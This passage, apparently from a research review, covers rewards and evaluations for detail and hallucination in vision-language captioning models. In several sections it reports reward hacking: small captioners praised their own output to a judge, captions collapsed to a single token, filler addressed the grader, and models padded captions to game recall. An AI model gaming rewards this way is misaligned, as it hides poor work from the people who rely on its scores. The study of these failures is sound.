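If tuning moves a model from the first row to the second, each caption covers as much as before, so a benchmark that scores single captions shows no change. But someone who samples ten captions, for example to train another model, gets half as many objects across them. Moving from the first row to the third also removes all variety in which objects the captions mention, but every caption improves. Moving to the last row halves coverage, while the captions stay varied.

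Repetition within a caption is also different from similarity between captions. When Lee made the tuned models write longer captions, they kept mentioning the same objects within one description, but this doesn't show whether a second description would be the same. Likewise, the missing facts that *ClaimDiff-RL* counted under holistic rewards show lost coverage, but not whether the captions sampled for one image became more alike.

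Typicality bias alone could make sampled captions much more alike while hardly changing the one produced by greedy decoding. It raises every caption's probability to the same power, which doesn't change their order, so the most probable caption stays the same. Greedy decoding doesn't always find that caption, but it should usually produce something similar before and after tuning. The large losses of coverage that Lee measured under greedy decoding therefore probably have another cause, such as rewards or preference pairs that favour captions with fewer claims.

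## Can rewarding completeness bring the detail back?

Rewarding completeness can bring back much of the lost detail. In several recent experiments, tuned models either described more of the image than the base model did, or described nearly as much while removing most of the base model's false objects. A reward for completeness alone does little to penalize guessing and padding, so the better methods also check accuracy. However, many of the tests used to evaluate these methods closely resemble the reward used in training.

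### Answering questions from the caption

CapRL, introduced in 2025, scores a caption by how useful it is to a reader who can't see the image. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, describe the method and extend it to video. The reward takes five steps:

1. Strong vision-language models write multiple-choice questions about each training image.
2. A filter keeps a question only if a vision-language model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that general knowledge is enough to answer.
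3. The captioning model writes a group of captions without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only language model answers the questions from each caption alone, with the answer options in random order.
5. The share of correct answers becomes the caption's reward, and GRPO reinforces the captions that beat the group's average.

With M for the text-only model and a for the correct answers, the reward for a caption c over N sampled questions is

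$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c, q_k) = a_k\big]$$

For a question about the frisbee's colour, a caption that says "a red frisbee" earns credit and one that says "a toy" does not. The reward can therefore favour specificity as well as coverage. Surprisingly few questions are needed. In a test with 20,000 training images, one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. One question is probably enough to help this much because the captioner doesn't see it in advance, so it has to describe whatever might come up.

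Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way. Training raised its coverage on HAT, a test of caption hallucination, from 59.3 to 73.7 and its factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. Its coverage was also higher than that of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B (69.7). HAT differs from the reward because it scores the captions directly. In a second test, which is almost the same as the reward, a text-only model answers questions from the captions. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 48.3.

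### What the questions don't cover

This reward favours guessing, as we can show with the same kind of arithmetic that explains why error penalties favour omission. Suppose a question has four options. If the caption doesn't mention the relevant fact, the text-only model has to guess and is right 25% of the time. If the caption states the fact with probability p of being correct, the model is right about p of the time. Stating the fact therefore raises the expected reward whenever the captioner is more than 25% sure of it. In the earlier example, the threshold for caption A under a precision-based reward was 80%.

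Invented objects can reduce the reward even less. The questions are about things that other models detected in the image, so few of them will concern a bicycle that isn't there. A caption can mention the bicycle without losing any reward, unless the mention causes the text-only model to answer another question incorrectly.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, show a training curve in which the captions' correctness drops markedly late in training while the reward keeps rising. They suggest that the model learns to answer the questions while hallucinating details that the questions don't cover.

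They also tested the released CapRL-3B model against its base. It answered more questions (51.1% against 45.8%), but its average correctness fell from 67.8 to 66.9, and correctness declined on seven of nine datasets. This conflicts with the small rise in factuality that Yang and colleagues report. Both accuracy tests are based on the same earlier method but use different images, and both changes are small.

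The loss of accuracy is clearer for video. The table compares Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training with the question-answering reward, on benchmarks that match captions against reference descriptions.

| | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 | 48.6 → 58.5 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 | 36.9 → 51.5 |
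| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 | 43.6 → 61.7 |

Coverage improved greatly, but precision fell on all three. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the longer captions, which have more room for errors, and partly to details that are correct but missing from the references. Hallucination therefore probably increased less than the table suggests.

Padding is a related problem, since a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. *CapRL++* adds a length reward that stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens, then falls linearly to zero at 3,072. Without it, captions kept growing during training until more than 30% hit the length limit and were cut off. With it, captions were shorter but scored about the same on several video benchmarks, so much of the extra text had added little information. The length reward only discourages extreme padding,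 since a rambling caption of 2,000 tokens still receives the maximum.

### Paying for accuracy as well

A direct remedy is to reward accuracy and completeness together. Tang and colleagues use two rewards:

- **Completeness** is the share of questions about the image that a judge model answers correctly from the caption. On average, each training image has ten questions, written by several vision-language models to make them more varied.
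- **Correctness** comes from splitting the caption into at most five short statements. A judge model looks at the image and gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average.

The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{complete}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correct}}$$

Their α is 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on correctness. With five statements and five questions, one false statement lowers the reward by 0.19 and one unanswered question lowers it by 0.01. Yet the trained model did not start writing short, safe captions. Tang and colleagues chose the weight because hallucinations are sparse, and that sparsity may also explain the result. If all the captions in a GRPO group are about equally correct, small differences in completeness determine which ones training reinforces, however low their weight.

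They also trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and tested it on images of charts (ChartQA) and images containing text (OCRBench).

| | Charts: questions answered | Charts: correctness | Text: questions answered | Text: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
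| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the captions more accurate but caused the familiar loss of detail on images with text, where the share of questions answered fell by almost 10 points. There was no such loss on charts, perhaps because chart questions often need an exact value, which a more accurate caption is more likely to give. Rewarding completeness alone didn't help the model answer more questions about images with text. The model trained with the combined reward beat the base model on all four measures and answered the most questions in both sets.

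Across all nine datasets in each test, tuning the base model raised the share of questions answered from 50.1% to 52.8%, but raised correctness only slightly, from 70.2 to 70.6. Both tests work much like the corresponding rewards. In a test less like the rewards, a larger model compared the captions with those of three other models, and the tuned model's score rose from 41.4 to 46.4.

The correctness reward builds partly on *Painting with Words*, a 2025 paper that introduced DCScore. DCScore splits a caption into small units of information and measures precision and recall over them. The paper's tuning method, FeedQuill, uses judgments of such units to decide which captions to prefer, so a caption can lose for leaving something out as well as for getting something wrong.

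*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of a reward with and without coverage. The team trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, on COCO photographs with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. They kept the model frozen and trained only a short prompt placed before the instruction. One reward was the precision of the objects mentioned, and the other was their F1, which combines precision with recall.

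| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With the precision reward, the model stopped mentioning most of the objects in the photographs. With the F1 reward, it reached almost the same precision and lost only about one point of recall. Only the reward changed, so this is among the strongest evidence that the loss of coverage comes from what the reward leaves out.

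The F1 reward did not increase coverage, however, and the test used the same COCO object labels and nearly the same formula as the reward. Average caption length also fell from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant and hallucinated text, but COCO's labels can't show whether colours or background details were lost too, or whether the captions describe relations between objects correctly. For example, one tuned caption mentions zebras "standing on top of each other", and the reward checks only that there are zebras.

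This result is much better than what Long and colleagues got from a similar reward for the whole caption, which increased both coverage and hallucination. One possible reason is that InstructBLIP mentioned many more false objects to begin with. More than a quarter of the objects it mentioned weren't in the image, so removing them could raise F1 a great deal without increasing coverage.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the human labels used in training with the output of an object detector. The share of captions with a false object then fell to 22.3%, compared with 17.8% with human labels, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on human labels. They don't report coverage for that run, and all of their results come from single training runs.

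### Scores that reward brevity, padding or praise

When a judge model gives one score for accuracy, completeness and style, the captioning model learns to write whatever that judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues tried two judges with the same 3-billion-parameter captioner. The first had been trained partly on short captions from image-generation data, and it scored short captions higher. During training, the captions got shorter until the model wrote only ":description". The second judge, an untuned copy of the captioner, scored long captions higher, and the captions became long passages only loosely connected to the image.

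The second run still raised the average on question-answering tests from 39.9 to 42.5, so some of the added text was useful. With the question-answering reward, the average was 48.3. The first run lowered the average to 38.4, a surprisingly small drop for a model whose captions had collapsed.

In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) found a third exploit. One of their baselines used a judge that saw the image, a reference caption and the model's caption, and scored the model's caption from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and quality. Two smaller captioners, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. On most test images, they wrote that the description was "absolutely correct and complete" and "absolutely clear and detailed".

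The judge gave these captions high rewards. But when another model compared the captions, the 3-billion-parameter version beat its base model only 7.8% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter captioner trained with the same reward did not collapse and won 67.2% of the time. Training on a judge's score therefore doesn't always cause this failure, but a method that seems reliable on one model can still fail on another.

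The question-answering reward can also leave filler in captions. Huang and colleagues report that CapRL-3B often ends its captions with a comment that the description should give a text model "sufficient information to answer any related questions about the image". The comment contains no facts about the image. It might have survived training because the reward didn't penalize it, or because it makes the text-only model more likely to commit to an answer.

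### Rubrics written from the model's own gaps

RubiCap replaces the overall score with a list of specific things that the model's caption should have got right. Its authors build the list, called a rubric, before training:

1. Five vision-language models describe an image, and so does the model that will be trained.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image and all the captions. It treats a detail as established only if at least three of the five models mention it.
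3. It looks for established details that the trained model's caption missed or got wrong, and writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each one. For a photograph of a cake, a criterion might require the caption to include the words written on it.
4. Each criterion gets a weight of 3 for a critical failure such as a hallucinated main object, 2 for an important gap such as a missing secondary object, and 1 for a minor one.

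During GRPO, a text-only model checks each new caption against the criteria. With w for the weights and y equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

If a caption passes one critical criterion and one minor one but fails an important one, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. Self-praise such as "absolutely correct and complete" doesn't raise the score, because it doesn't describe what is written on the cake. But the judge can't see the image, so it can't reliably catch a false claim that no criterion covers.

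Huang and colleagues trained three sizes of captioner on 50,000 images and had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of captions. The table shows how often each tuned model won on images from PixMoCap, a dataset captioned by human experts.

| Reward | 7B against its base | 7B against humans | 3B against its base | 3B against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| Word overlap with a reference | 59.6% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 35.8% |
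| Judge's score, no reference | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 37.4% |
| Judge's score, with reference | 67.2% | 59.4% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Rubrics | 70.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% | 42.8% |

The rubrics did best throughout, but in the comparisons with the base models they beat the judge without a reference by only a few points. The content of the criteria mattered more than the choice of judge. When four general criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, replaced the image-specific ones, the 3B model's win rate against its base dropped from 67.6% to 55.6%. Replacing the small text-only judge with a 72-billion-parameter model that could see the image made almost no difference. The win rate also rose from 58.2% with one model supplying captions for the rubrics to 65.2% with three.

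Human annotators also preferred the tuned 7B model, which won 70% of its comparisons, but the win rate doesn't show what improved. The annotators noted that the base model often mixed Chinese, Japanese or Arabic text into its English captions, so some of the tuned model's advantage over it may come from fixing this problem. The CAPTURE score for detailed captions rose only from 57.6 to 59.4 for the 7B model and from 56.9 to 57.9 for the 3B model, and it fell slightly for the 2B model.

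CaptionQA provides better evidence of added detail. This benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about an image, which must be answered from the caption alone. Huang and colleagues asked the models to keep their captions within limits of 100 to 600 words. At 100 words, the tuned 7B model scored 12.0% higher than its base model, and the tuned 3B model scored 9.5% higher than its base model. The tuned 7B model also beat an untuned 32-billion-parameter model at limits of up to 300 words. Longer captions can't easily explain these gains, so the tuned models probably included more useful facts per word.

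GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored anonymous captions from five sources and gave the tuned 7B model the lowest penalty for hallucination, below its base model's. It rated the tuned model's captions about as complete as those of a 72-billion-parameter model. Accuracy and detail both seem to have improved over the same base model, but neither result comes from counting the claims in a caption. CaptionQA doesn't closely resemble the rubric reward. The judge's ranking is more similar, because the ranking and the reward both rely on language models' judgments of what a good caption contains.

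Detailed captions are also useful as training data. Huang and colleagues had their tuned models describe about 3.5 million images, then trained new vision-language models on the captions. These models averaged 43.0 to 43.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for a model trained on GPT-4V's captions. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues kept the images in two existing datasets but replaced the captions, which raised the average score by 2.0 and 2.8 points. Neither comparison includes captions from the untuned base model, so neither shows how much of the gain is due to preference tuning.

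### Which extra details should count?

Anyone designing a reward for completeness has to decide how much credit to give true details that no question, label or reference mentions. Full credit encourages the model to add trivia, but withholding credit means treating the reference as complete. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) give such details half credit, up to a limit. Their method, CuRe, sorts the claims in a video caption into categories, checks each claim against the video and matches the supported ones with claims from a reference caption generated by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

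Within one category, let C be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number that also match the reference, and R the number of reference claims. The precision and recall terms are

$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S-M)}{C} \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\,u}{R + 0.5\,u} \qquad u = \min(S-M,\; R-M)$$

The reward is 0.7p + 0.3r, averaged over the categories, minus a penalty for excessive length. Because of the limit u, unmatched details can add to recall only if they don't outnumber the reference claims still missing.

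Suppose the reference makes 10 claims and the model's caption makes 12. The video supports 9 of the caption's claims, and 6 of those 9 match the reference. The second column adds 10 details that are true but not in the reference, such as the colours of background items.

| | Original caption | With 10 more true details |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Recall term | 0.65 | 0.67 |
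| Recall term without the limit | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Reward before the length penalty | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Ten extra details lower the reward, even though all of them are true. Adding just one detail that the reference mentions would raise it to 0.68. Gao and colleagues found that without the limit, the model could exploit the recall term by adding correct but redundant details. The limit prevents this, but it also means that Gemini's choice of what to mention largely determines which details the model learns to include. With a more descriptive reference, the same reward would favour more detail.

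The tuned model did better than its base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on most measures. On VCapsBench, where a text-only model answers questions about a video from the caption, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.8% and coverage from 71.5% to 78.6%. The share of inconsistent answers fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.8%. On DREAM-1K, precision rose from 33.4% to 48.2%, but recall, which measures completeness, fell slightly from 38.3% to 36.3%. The DREAM-1K result fits a reward that puts 70% of its weight on precision. DREAM-1K is also more similar to the reward than VCapsBench is, because it compares captions with reference descriptions.

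These gains aren't due to the reward alone. Before reinforcement learning on 8,000 videos, the model was trained to imitate 78,144 captions, also from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The base model it was compared with had neither stage of training. Imitation can add detail by itself, as it did in OPA-DPO.

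## How do evaluations weigh lost detail against fewer errors?

Any score that ranks captions weighs false claims against missing ones. Relative to omissions, hallucination rates penalize false claims very heavily, while F1 and tests that answer questions from the caption penalize them fairly lightly. A tuned model can therefore beat its base model on one measure and lose to it on another. Blind readers report missing information more often than false information, but false information can do them more harm.

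### What each measure can detect

The table shows how each measure should respond, given how it works, to three altered versions of the accurate caption "A border collie leaps for a red frisbee while a woman watches from a bench". The first version leaves out the woman and the bench. The second mentions everything but uses the less exact "dog", "frisbee" and "person". The third adds a child who isn't there.

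| Measure | Woman and bench left out | Vaguer words | False child added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (CHAIR) | Same | Same | Worse |
| Object coverage (recall, Cover) | Worse | Same | Same |
| Object F1 | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Share of atomic facts that are true | Same | Same | Worse |
| Number of true atomic facts | Worse | Worse | Same |
| Questions answered from the caption | Worse if a question asks about them | Worse if a question asks for the breed or colour | Worse only if a question concerns the child |
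| Pairwise preference | Usually worse | Usually worse | Usually worse |

Metrics based on object lists don't detect vaguer wording, because "border collie" and "dog" both count as one correct mention of a dog, and the frisbee's colour doesn't count at all. A model could describe everything in a photograph more vaguely while its CHAIR, recall and F1 scores stayed the same. Counting atomic facts detects more of the lost detail, because "the frisbee is red" counts as a separate fact, which the vaguer caption leaves out.

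### Yes-or-no questions

POPE is missing from the table because it doesn't score captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it as a more stable way to measure hallucination than scoring descriptions. A model that recognises objects well but rarely mentions them in captions can still get a high score on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, compared POPE with two measures of detailed captions, factuality and coverage. To measure factuality, GPT-4o splits a caption into short statements and checks each one against the image and a human-written description. The score is the share of statements that are true. To measure coverage, a language model answers about 50 multiple-choice questions per image using only the caption. The table shows five of the eight models they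 tested.

| | POPE | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 86.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.1 | 56.3 | 30.5 |
| Idefics2-8B | 86.2 | 85.2 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 87.8 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4V | 81.8 | 78.6 | 52.6 |

The first three models are almost tied on POPE, but their factuality ranges from 44.4 to 85.2. GPT-4V has the lowest POPE score of all eight models and the highest coverage. Across the eight, POPE and factuality correlate at about −0.4. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results give no sign that POPE predicts how accurate a model's captions are.

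Looking only at errors can be misleading. Idefics2-8B, for example, had the highest factuality of the eight models but by far the lowest coverage, which Lee and colleagues attribute to training that favoured short answers.

*THRONE*, a benchmark for free-form descriptions, provides further evidence against relying on direct questions. Models that made fewer errors when answering specific questions about an image often made more errors when describing it.

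### The same trade-off without preference tuning

In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues evaluated six decoding-time methods, which work without retraining, on both hallucination and coverage. VCD and M3ID favour words whose probability depends strongly on the image. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the image influences the next word. CEI and AFTER modify the model's internal activations.

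The team applied each method to three 7-billion-parameter models and had them describe 500 COCO photographs. Each cell gives the share of captions that mention an object not in the photograph, followed by object recall.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 46.6% / 79.6% | 33.0% / 64.7% | 50.8% / 75.7% |
| VCD | 53.8% / 80.0% | 42.6% / 69.9% | 59.2% / 74.8% |
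| M3ID | 56.2% / 82.2% | 40.8% / 65.2% | 69.8% / 74.0% |
| AGLA | 55.2% / 78.2% | 29.6% / 59.4% | 51.0% / 72.4% |
| CAAC | 38.2% / 74.4% | 30.0% / 64.8% | 38.6% / 72.8% |
| CEI | 31.0% / 68.6% | 30.6% / 64.5% | 30.4% / 69.2% |
| AFTER | 39.6% / 76.5% | 25.8% / 62.9% | 30.6% / 69.4% |

Ten of the 18 combinations reduced the share of captions with a false object, and recall fell in nine of those ten. The exception was CAAC on LLaVA-NeXT, where recall rose by 0.1 points. The other eight combinations increased hallucination, and four of them also lowered recall.

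Fazli and colleagues report that, for LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination correlates with recall on COCO at 0.73 and with Cover on AMBER at 0.70. The same calculation on their published results gives 0.90 and 0.77, respectively, for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP. Five of the six correlations are high, but each comes from only seven points, so the exact values mean little.

Methods that reduced errors varied widely in their effect on detail. CAAC lowered InstructBLIP's share of captions with a false object by 12.2 points and its recall by 2.9 points. CEI lowered the same share for LLaVA-1.5 by 15.6 points, but it also lowered recall by 11 points. On AMBER, AFTER reduced LLaVA-1.5's share of descriptions with a false object from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. AFTER also made LLaVA-NeXT's COCO captions about a quarter longer while lowering their recall, a pattern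 similar to RLAIF-V's.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the methods on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen to require the image. Reducing hallucination did not reliably improve the answers. Average accuracy fell in 13 of the 18 combinations, and only two improved fine-grained perception by more than one point. On LLaVA-NeXT, VCD scored highest even though it had increased hallucination.

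These results are weaker evidence that the methods harm other abilities. The models answered only 28% to 35% of the questions correctly, while guessing among four options would average 25%. Eleven of the 18 changes in average accuracy were no larger than 1.2 points, which is about the standard error of a single score.

Because none of these methods uses preference data, preference tuning can't be the only cause of the trade-off between hallucination and coverage. A likely common cause is that the base model's confidence only partly separates real objects from false ones, so almost anything that makes the model name fewer objects will remove some of both. Fazli and colleagues describe a pattern in the results but don't claim a mechanism. Either way, a lower hallucination rate after preference tuning doesn't show that the model has become better at recognising what is in an image.

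### Attention and the choice of measure

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Attention Never Fades* that models can make fewer errors without losing detail, at least for common objects. They compared five methods on LLaVA-1.5, using CHAIR's object lists. One of the methods, Volcano, has a model revise its first answer using its own feedback, while the other four intervene during generation.

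| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0 |
| OPERA | 84.5% | 78.8% | 81.6 |
| VCD | 83.2% | 77.5% | 80.3 |
| Volcano | 87.6% | 77.8% | 82.4 |
| PAI | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5 |
| SPARC | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7 |

PAI increases attention to the whole image, especially to the parts that already receive the most. It raised precision by 5.9 points and lowered recall by 7.0. To find out why, Jung and colleagues recorded the attention pattern at each of the first 100 tokens of 3,000 captions. With this kind of amplification, the pattern hardly changed from one token to the next, so the captions drew on fewer parts of the image.

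SPARC, the method the paper proposes, strengthens attention only to the parts of the image where attention has just risen above its recent average. It raised precision by three points and recall by half a point. In a human comparison of 100 captions, it also scored higher than the base model on both.

More detailed measures give a different result. In Lee and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, SPARC raised coverage from 34.3 to 44.9 but lowered factuality from 52.8 to 50.2. VCD, which lowered both precision and recall in the CHAIR comparison, raised coverage to 39.3 and lowered factuality to 44.6 in this test. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different images, and Lee and colleagues combined captions from five prompts into one. Still, CHAIR counts only COCO's 80 object categories, which leave out most of what a detailed caption describes, so both methods may have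 added true and false details that CHAIR missed.

Detailed measures also have errors. Lee and colleagues tested their factuality score on accurate human-written captions and on copies with deliberate mistakes.

| Caption | Factuality |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 62.8 |
| False object added | 52.3 |
| Attributes changed | 60.9 |
| Relations changed | 51.9 |

GPT-4o marked more than a third of the statements in the accurate captions as false, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its limited understanding of images. The score barely fell when attributes were wrong, so it could easily fail to show that a model had become worse at describing colours or materials. For comparing two captioners, the score had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments, higher than two older measures of the same kind (0.63 and 0.68). Omissions are even harder to judge, as the weak agreement between Gemini and GPT-5.2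 on missing facts showed.

### Questions with a purpose

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure whether a caption contains the information a particular use requires. They worked with human experts to list the information that matters in four areas: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. Language models wrote questions from these lists, and automatic filtering and human checks left 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A text-only model answers them from the caption and can choose "Cannot answer from the caption" for any question that isn't yes-or-no.

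Like the question-answering reward used for CapRL, this format can detect lost specificity. The "cannot answer" option also helps separate omissions from errors, as it did in CapProbe, but imperfectly, because the text-only model sometimes guesses. When given no caption, it chose "cannot answer" at most 92.6% of the time.

How well a model answered questions about images was a poor guide to how informative its captions were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differed in accuracy by only 1.1 points when they answered from the images, but by 17.2 points when a text-only model answered from their captions. Even for the strongest proprietary models, replacing the image with a caption lowered accuracy by 9.2 to 16.4 points.

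Longer captions helped only up to a point. When the prompt asked for a detailed description instead of a very short one, average length rose from 21 to 317 words and scores rose by 33.8 points. Asking for a "very long and detailed" caption raised the average to 471 words but added only 0.35 points. Giving the models the list of relevant topics lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories, partly because the models filled in the list like a form instead of describing the image.

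### Which caption people prefer

In a pairwise test, judges pick the better of two captions without being told how much each error or omission should count. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 such judgments on detailed captions by 14 models and by people. Annotators were told to consider both precision and informativeness, penalise hallucinations strictly and ignore length. But if two captions were about equally good, they were to mark down one that was noticeably too long.

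Pairwise judgments can reward specificity that object lists miss. One model described a mural as showing "a woman", and another called her a possible deity or spiritual figure. Both descriptions were accurate, but annotators preferred the more specific one.

The annotators also tended to prefer longer captions despite the instructions. Always choosing the longer caption would have matched their verdict in 58.5% of comparisons, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o as a judge and 68.3% for a second human annotator. Longer captions may have won because they contained more information, or because length itself impressed the annotators. A win rate doesn't show which, or whether a caption won by adding true details or by avoiding false ones.

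Cheng and colleagues also used the human judgments to check other measures. POPE barely separated good captioners from bad ones. CIDEr, the metric that earlier reward-trained captioners optimised, correlated at −0.28 with the human ranking of the models. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.94 when it was given a human-written description. Much of the disagreement between annotators came from different views about which parts of an image to emphasise, so even perfect perception wouldn't produce a single correct ranking.

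### How many true claims is one false claim worth?

A simple score makes the trade-off between errors and omissions explicit. With T true claims and F false ones, let

$$\text{score} = T - \lambda F$$

λ is the number of true claims needed to make up for one false claim. In the earlier example of an image with 10 facts, caption A makes 8 true claims and 2 false ones, and caption B makes 5 true claims and no false ones. A scores 8 − 2λ and B scores 5, so B scores higher when λ is above 1.5. B is therefore the better caption if a false claim does twice as much harm as a true one does good (λ = 2), but A is better if the two count equally (λ = 1).

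With a reward of 1 for a true claim and a penalty of λ for a false one, the earlier confidence threshold for adding a claim becomes

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1.5, the threshold is 60%. Working backwards from the threshold gives the λ implied by other measures.

| Measure | Confidence needed to add a claim | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option question, no "cannot answer" option | 25% | 0.33 |
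| Four-option question, CaptionQA scoring | 30% | 0.43 |
| F1, starting from caption A | 40% | 0.67 |
| One false claim cancels one true claim | 50% | 1 |
| Precision, starting from caption A | 80% | 4 |
| Precision, starting from caption B | 100% | No limit |

The CaptionQA figure comes from its scoring rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 1/K + 0.05 for "cannot answer", where K is the number of other options. With four other options, "cannot answer" earns 0.30. Stating a fact with confidence p earns p on average, so including the fact scores better than leaving it out whenever p is above 0.30. Yang and colleagues describe the rule as favouring precision over hallucinated detail. That is true compared with a test that forces a guess, but relative to "cannot answer", a wrong answer loses only 0.30 while a right answer gains 0.70.

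The way a benchmark combines factuality and coverage can also change which model ranks higher. Idefics2-8B has a higher ordinary average of the two than LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 49.3 to 43.4. But its harmonic mean, which F1 uses, is only 23.2, compared with 39.6 for LLaVA-1.5, and is the lowest of the eight models Lee and colleagues tested. A reader who sees only a combined score can't tell that Idefics2 leaves out most of the image. DCScore has the same limitation unless a study also reports its component scores.

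### Comparing captions of the same length

Longer captions usually contain more errors, so another approach is to compare models at the same length. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, propose a method called LeHaCE, which doesn't require cutting captions short:

1. A model describes the same 256 photographs under 25 different instructions, which lead to captions of different lengths.
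2. For each instruction, the researchers record the average length in words, ℓ, and the hallucination rate, H.
3. They fit a straight line through the 25 points and read off the rate at any chosen length.

The line is

$$H(\ell) = \beta\,\ell + \alpha$$

The slope β measures how quickly hallucination rises as captions get longer. The table gives the estimated share of captions with a false object for four of the 12 models.

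| | At 20 words | At 80 words | Increase per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6% | 37.5% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0% | 21.8% | 2.3 points |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.2% | 48.6% | 6.7 points |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.3% | 28.6% | 3.2 points |

InstructBLIP ranked first of the 12 models at 20 words but seventh at 80. A study that used a single prompt could have ranked it almost anywhere in between, depending on how long a response the prompt produced. The straight line fitted well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between length and the share of false object mentions. Wei and colleagues also found that LeHaCE gave more consistent results than simple averages across different sets of prompts, provided each set contained at least four or five.

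The link between length and error also appears outside ordinary photographs. In *HalluCXR* (2026), vision-language models answered questions about chest X-rays. Hallucinations appeared in 34.6% of answers with about 170 to 410 characters and in 97.3% of those with at least 1,881. Very short answers had a higher rate than the 170-to-410 group, 59.1%, largely because one model wrote briefly and often made mistakes.

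*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that cropping the image or giving the model a richer prompt made hallucinations appear earlier in the text. This suggests that length isn't the only cause of hallucinations, and that models also hallucinate when they generate a complete and coherent description from too little visual information.

LeHaCE has a more serious weakness for preference tuning. Like Lee's length-matched comparison, it doesn't account for how captions of equal length can cover very different shares of an image. Matching recall avoids this problem. So does limiting caption length and scoring captions on the questions they can answer, as Huang and colleagues did when testing their captioners on CaptionQA.

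### Who bears the cost?

False claims in captions are especially harmful to blind readers, who often cannot check them. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) describes research in which blind people trusted an image-captioning system too much, even when its output made little sense. In another study, false output from a computer vision system misled blind users so badly that human help couldn't fully correct their understanding. The paper argues that the right balance of precision and recall depends on the use. A system that labels photographs for sighted people searching the web can act on much lower confidence than one that describes a street to a blind pedestrian.

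But omissions seem to be the more common complaint. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind and low-vision people rated how often they encountered different errors when using AI to describe products.

| Type of error | Average frequency rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partly correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Extra incorrect details | 3.01 |
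| Completely made up | 2.66 |

These ratings measure how often people notice a problem, not how much harm it does. Someone who wants to know the flavour of a soup will notice when the caption doesn't mention it, but may not notice when it names the wrong one, so the ratings probably understate false claims. The study also reports that partly correct captions are harder to assess and can have life-threatening consequences. Participants became cautious in such situations and turned to other people or better-tested tools, such as talking labels for medicines.

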